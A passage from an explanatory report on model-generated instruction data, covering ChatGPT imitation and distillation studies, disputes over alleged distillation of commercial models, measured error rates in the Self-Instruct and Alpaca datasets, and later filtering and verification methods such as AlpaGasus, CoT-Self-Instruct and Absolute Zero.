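ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted examples closed almost two thirds of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model, while the broad data widened it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a specific behaviour was feasible, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, or a better base model.

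These scores probably reflect the form of the answers as well as knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference exactly. The targeted examples had the short answers this test requires, while the conversations trained the models to write at length. A model could therefore give the right name but be marked wrong because the name was part of a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged this tension between conversational training and the tests. The drop from 20 to 15 is weak evidence that the model had lost knowledge, and some of the rise to 27 may be due to shorter answers. Even so, the broad imitations sounded much more like ChatGPT than their knowledge justified.

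Imitating style had some practical value. As the Berkeley models learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did, their outputs became less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues considered imitation a useful substitute for expensive human-written data when the base model was already strong.

### Distillation after 2023

Later work showed that distillation could transfer more than style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to build about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. One of these models, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning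 instead of R1's examples.

This is a much larger gain in ability than the broad imitations of 2023 achieved, but the method had also changed. DeepSeek used about 15 times as many examples as Alpaca, most of them with worked reasoning, and discarded reasoning examples with wrong answers. Self-Instruct and Alpaca had kept any answer that passed some simple filters. The Qwen models were also much stronger than LLaMA. The result agrees with the Berkeley finding that targeted data and a good base model matter most, but it also shows that models can acquire a wider range of abilities this way than the 2023 experiments suggested. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so this was distillation but not imitation.

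Imitation of other companies' models has become an international dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, though it called distillation itself a legitimate method. In September, a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list, and OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The agencies' account has weak points, such as listing GPT-5 among the source models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out months after the first version of R1. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American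 companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba, which Anthropic had already accused in June, did not answer the newspaper's request for comment, as Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The alleged campaigns share Alpaca's basic procedure of prompting a stronger model and training on its answers, and the same kind of contract term is at issue. But the 16 million exchanges are about 300 times the size of the Alpaca dataset, and the accused companies sell competing models. The US agencies also describe efforts to extract reasoning and programming skills through hidden accounts and intermediaries, whereas the Stanford team named its source, published its data and prohibited commercial use.

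## Errors in the generated data and what they do to models

### A hand check of 200 examples

The pipeline's filters don't test answers for correctness, so Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand. One of the authors judged 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one of its instances.

| Part of the example | Judged valid |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | 92% |
| Input, given the instruction | 79% |
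| Output, given both | 58% |
| All three | 54% |

The standard error of the last figure is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) = 0.035

which gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. The true share is therefore probably between 47% and 61%. This range doesn't allow for the judgment of a single rater, who seems to have been lenient. Among the examples rated fully valid is an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that ends with wrapping the lace around the shoe and tucking in the loose end. Another is a request for a random password, which GPT-3 answered with a Python function for making one.

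The rater did reject code elsewhere, when GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python that return a stored salary. In another faulty example, the task was to find the job candidate with the highest salary, but the input gave five unexplained numbers for each person and the output was just "Highest salary". A third instruction asked for an author's attitude towards part-time work without supplying a text, so GPT-3 wrote a paragraph and then described the attitude in it. A model trained on such examples could learn to invent missing material instead of asking the user for it.

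Wang and colleagues also expected problems that don't show up in single examples. They thought the method would help most with the kinds of task that were common in GPT-3's original training data, and that the model might remain unreliable on unusual or creative requests. They worried that repeated generation could amplify stereotypes and slurs, and they saw a related bias in the unbalanced classification labels GPT-3 produced. They did not measure the extent of the problems they expected.

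### A harder test of the dataset

Yizhong Wang was also the first author of a much broader evaluation. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 13B on each of twelve instruction datasets, using the same chat format and two passes through the data. They then ran six tests:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- The coding score is the share of 164 programming problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts.
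- GSM has school mathematics problems.
- BBH is the BIG-bench Hard collection of difficult tasks.
- TyDiQA has questions about short texts in 11 languages.
- The win rate is the share of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to that of text-davinci-003.

| Training data | MMLU | Coding | GSM | BBH | TyDiQA | Win rate | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
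| None (base model) | 42.3 | 28.6 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | – | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 12.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| Self-Instruct dataset | 30.4 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 23.9 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 8.4 | 26.9 |
| Alpaca dataset | 45.0 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| Alpaca instructions, GPT-4 answers | 46.9 | 36.6 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |

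The Self-Instruct dataset had the second-lowest average of the twelve, and LLaMA did worse on all five ability tests after training on it. Its MMLU score ended up only 5 points above the roughly 25 expected from guessing, since each question has four options. Each of the other eleven datasets raised the MMLU score at least slightly. Training on Self-Instruct also cut the coding score by more than half. The drop in mathematics could be noise, because the team used only 200 of the problems, but the drops on MMLU and coding are too large for that.

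The win rate of 5.0% is much weaker evidence. Across the models, GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in a response. The model trained on the FLAN V2 collection had the highest MMLU score, 50.6, but the lowest win rate, 3.2%. Outputs in the Self-Instruct dataset are on average less than half as long as those in the Alpaca dataset, so a model trained on them was bound to do badly when GPT-4 was the judge.

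The average is low even without the win rate, which depends on the judge's preferences. It is 33.6 for the base model, 25.2 after training on the Self-Instruct dataset and 30.4 after training on the Alpaca dataset. The Self-Instruct dataset is still second from the bottom, and the Alpaca dataset drops below Unnatural Instructions, which averages 30.6.

Short outputs could also lower the other scores by discouraging a model from working through a problem. LLaMA 7B trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 37.4 on BBH when it answered directly, but 3.3 when it was supposed to reason first. Short outputs can only partly explain the Self-Instruct dataset's low scores, because Unnatural Instructions has even shorter outputs and the model trained on it did far better on MMLU and coding. MMLU answers are also just a single letter.

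Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspected that the data was poor because a weaker model, the original GPT-3, had written it. That is plausible, though the datasets also differ in their seeds, prompts and mix of tasks. Unlike GPT-3 in the original paper, LLaMA was trained on another model's output. GPT-3 might have made the same mistakes without any fine-tuning, but LLaMA 13B, which according to Meta outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks, could learn wrong answers to questions it would have got right. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 lost as much from training on its own output, and the original paper has no comparable tests of GPT-3's knowledge or coding. The effect on LLaMA also depended on the model's size. The 7-billion-parameter version's MMLU score rose from 31.5 to 35.6, while its coding score fell from 20.5 to 11.8.

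The same evaluation gives some support to the worry about social bias. On prompts designed to elicit hateful language about particular groups, 89% of the outputs were toxic after training on the Self-Instruct dataset, compared with 83% for the base model and 58% after training on the Alpaca dataset. The gap between the two tuned models is better evidence than the comparison with the base model, which is unreliable because the team cut off the base model's outputs at the first line break but let the tuned models continue.

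### Errors in the Alpaca dataset

The Alpaca dataset is a separate collection of instructions and answers generated by the stronger text-davinci-003, but it also has many errors. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) examined it in *DONKII*, along with two collections based on older research datasets, and sorted the errors they found into six types.

| Type of error | Example | Cases in the Alpaca sample |
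| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect output | An empty answer to a request for a flow chart | 13 |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | A wrong average | 14 |
| Noise | "No input required" left in the input field | 77 |
| Underspecified input | A request to summarise an article that isn't there | 13 |
| Model-modality mismatch | A request for a word cloud, or for a summary of a web page | 29 |
| Formatting | Missing spaces between words | 0 |

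One task in the Alpaca dataset was to calculate the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The answer correctly adds the numbers up to 34 but gives 34/5 as 6.4 instead of 6.8. In a case of underspecified input, the instruction was to write a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand, but the input was only "The article". text-davinci-003 generated a tweet saying that the rescue had freed 63 bears. GPT-3 had made a similar error when it made up a text about part-time work, so a stronger generator didn't remove this kind of error.

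These counts don't show how common errors are in the Alpaca dataset. Volunteers had already produced a cleaned version, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues took their 300 Alpaca examples from those that no longer appeared in it. They paired each with a similar example from the cleaned version. Three of them judged the pairs without knowing which was which, and they counted an error only if all three agreed. The proportions of error types may also be skewed, since volunteers using simple rules can find a leftover "No input required" far more easily than a wrong fact.

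Weber-Genzel and colleagues also looked for errors automatically. They trained small models on each dataset and ranked the examples by the average probability the models gave the words of the output, expecting wrong outputs to be less probable. For the Alpaca sample, the best ranking had an average precision (a measure of how well it puts errors first) of 55%, compared with 45% for a random order. This improvement is too small for the rankings to be used to clean a dataset without a person checking the results.

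In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to check the 52,002 examples in the Alpaca dataset. They gave it each example's instruction, input and answer, and asked it to score accuracy from 0 to 5 and then explain the score. They kept the examples that scored at least 4.5, which left 9,229, or 18%.

Not all of the other 82% were wrong. A threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples, and because the scores came in half-point steps, roughly 30,000 examples must have scored exactly 4.0. About a quarter of the dataset scored lower. The scores are ChatGPT's judgments, and nobody compared them with a full human check.

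Chen and colleagues then trained LLaMA 7B and 13B on the smaller set. On all four sets of test instructions, including the 252 from the Self-Instruct paper, GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on the full Alpaca dataset. In a human comparison of the 13B models on 160 prompts, the model trained on the smaller set won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times. A lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of 80.

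The differences on tests with fixed answers were much smaller. These are the scores for the 13B models, including one trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples. DROP tests reading comprehension, and the coding problems in the twelve-dataset comparison come from HumanEval.

| Test | Random 9,000 | Selected 9,229 | All 52,002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
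| HumanEval | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| MMLU | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

Training on the selected examples gave better scores on every test than training on the same number of random ones, so the filter did pick out more useful data. But compared with training on the full Alpaca dataset, it gained less than a point on three tests and lost almost two points on MMLU. Chen and colleagues conclude that quality can outweigh quantity, but the preference results support this better than these scores do. The amount of good data also mattered, since models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the one trained on all of them. The filter also kept only 85 of 718 coding examples, and the 7B model showed no advantage in coding skills.

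### Why flawed data can still help

GPT-3 improved after training on the Self-Instruct dataset even though almost half of the examples were faulty. Wang and colleagues argued that most of the faulty examples could still guide a model because they were in the right format or partly correct. The experiments by Kung and Peng and by Hewitt and colleagues on learning the form of an answer are consistent with this. *LIMA* (2023) argued for small datasets, using just 1,000 carefully prepared examples. But these studies didn't fill the training data with wrong answers, so they can't show how much harm such answers do.

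Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on a small scale, using data from Super-NaturalInstructions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on 117 tasks, once with errors in about 8% of the examples and once with those examples corrected. On unseen tasks, the model scored 35.7 ROUGE-L when trained with the errors and 35.9 when trained with the corrections. The model trained with the errors also correctly answered some of the questions that had wrong answers in its training data.

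They also found an error that did carry over. Because of a fault in its training data, the model T0 had only ever seen empty outputs for one wording of a question about whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they gave T0 a prompt with this wording, it always returned an empty output.

The training loss helps explain the difference. Suppose a share e of the answers to some kind of request is wrong. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, which gives the right answer a probability of 1 − e. If the wrong answers are all different, each gets a small probability, and the right answer remains the most likely one even when e is 0.42, the share of bad outputs in the hand check. If the wrong answers are all the same, that answer becomes the most likely one once e exceeds 0.5, and for T0's empty outputs e was 1.

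This picture is idealised, but it suggests that random errors do less harm than systematic ones. GPT-3's errors were probably a mix of both. Occasional wrong numbers may cancel out, but a model can learn patterns such as answering plain questions with code or inventing a missing text.

Badly worded instructions seem to be less of a problem than bad answers. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm to turn shortened LIMA instructions into strings that look like gibberish to people. The algorithm started from shuffled words and symbols and kept changing tokens to make language models more likely to reconstruct the original. Duan and colleagues then fine-tuned three base models on these strings, paired with the unchanged answers.

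Models trained on the garbled instructions were about as good as those trained on the readable ones, winning 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of comparisons against them. On a collection of tests with known answers, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% after training on the garbled instructions, 76.0% after training on the readable ones, and 62.7% when random tokens replaced the instructions. Duan and colleagues found that the models picked out the meaningful words and ignored much of the rest. The models could cope with a distorted instruction, but they did worse when the instruction had nothing to do with the answer. This is reassuring about the 8% of invalid instructions in the hand check, but it gives little evidence about the 42% of unacceptable outputs, because the answers in this experiment were good.

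The argument about form explains why GPT-3 could become much better at responding to requests despite the errors, but the errors still do harm. GPT-3 earned more top ratings when it was trained on outputs that text-davinci-003 had rewritten, and LLaMA's losses on MMLU and coding are hard to explain if wrong content has no effect.

### Checking the tasks that a model invents

Later methods still have a model write its own tasks but check the results more thoroughly. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model write out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it writes a task. For mathematics and similar subjects, the model sees two example problems, composes a new one of comparable difficulty and solves it step by step. It then attempts the problem several more times from scratch. If the most common answer differs from the original one,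 the program discards the problem as either wrongly solved or too hard.

Checking each answer against new attempts at the same problem would catch a slip such as 6.4 for 6.8 if most of the new attempts got the sum right. It would miss a mistake the model makes consistently, and it can throw out hard problems with correct solutions.

*Absolute Zero* avoids the first of these weaknesses by running code. In this method, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), a model invents its own programming exercises without any human-written training examples. Each exercise consists of a program p, an input i and an output o, where

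o = p(i)

The model has to work out a program, its input or its output from the other two. When the exercise is to predict the output, the model proposes only the program and the input. Python then runs the program to get the output, so the answer is correct even if the model would have got it wrong.

The method also rewards the model for proposing exercises of a useful difficulty. If the model solves an exercise in a share r of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − r, or zero if the model always or never solves it. The reward is highest for exercises the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, while four successes give 0.5. Self-Instruct did not control difficulty, and its word-overlap filter would accept a trivial task as long as the wording was new.

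This training raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter base model by 10.9 points, even though the exercises were all about code. Across mathematics and coding, the best model beat earlier models trained on human-selected problems by an average of 1.8 points. Those earlier models also used reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much better the method is than Self-Instruct.

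Python can't check the quality of a response to an open-ended request, such as an email turning down a job offer, so Yu and colleagues use a reward model, which is trained to score responses. They generate 32 new instructions from each pair of examples, have a model answer each instruction several times, and give the instruction the score of its worst answer. They keep only the instruction with the highest score, because they expect a clear and sensible request to rarely get a bad response.

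Yu and colleagues compared their method with Self-Instruct-style prompting, in which the same models wrote new tasks without reasoning first. They report that reasoning first improved results on mathematics and science tests and on two tests of open-ended requests, and that filtering improved them further. In the open-ended tests, their data beat the Self-Instruct version whether or not they filtered the Self-Instruct data, so the improvement came from better tasks as well as stricter selection. The new instructions were more complex and drew longer answers, and length could have distorted these results, as it did with GPT-4's judgments in 2023. Yu and colleagues therefore adjusted the reward scores for length during the training of every method they compared.
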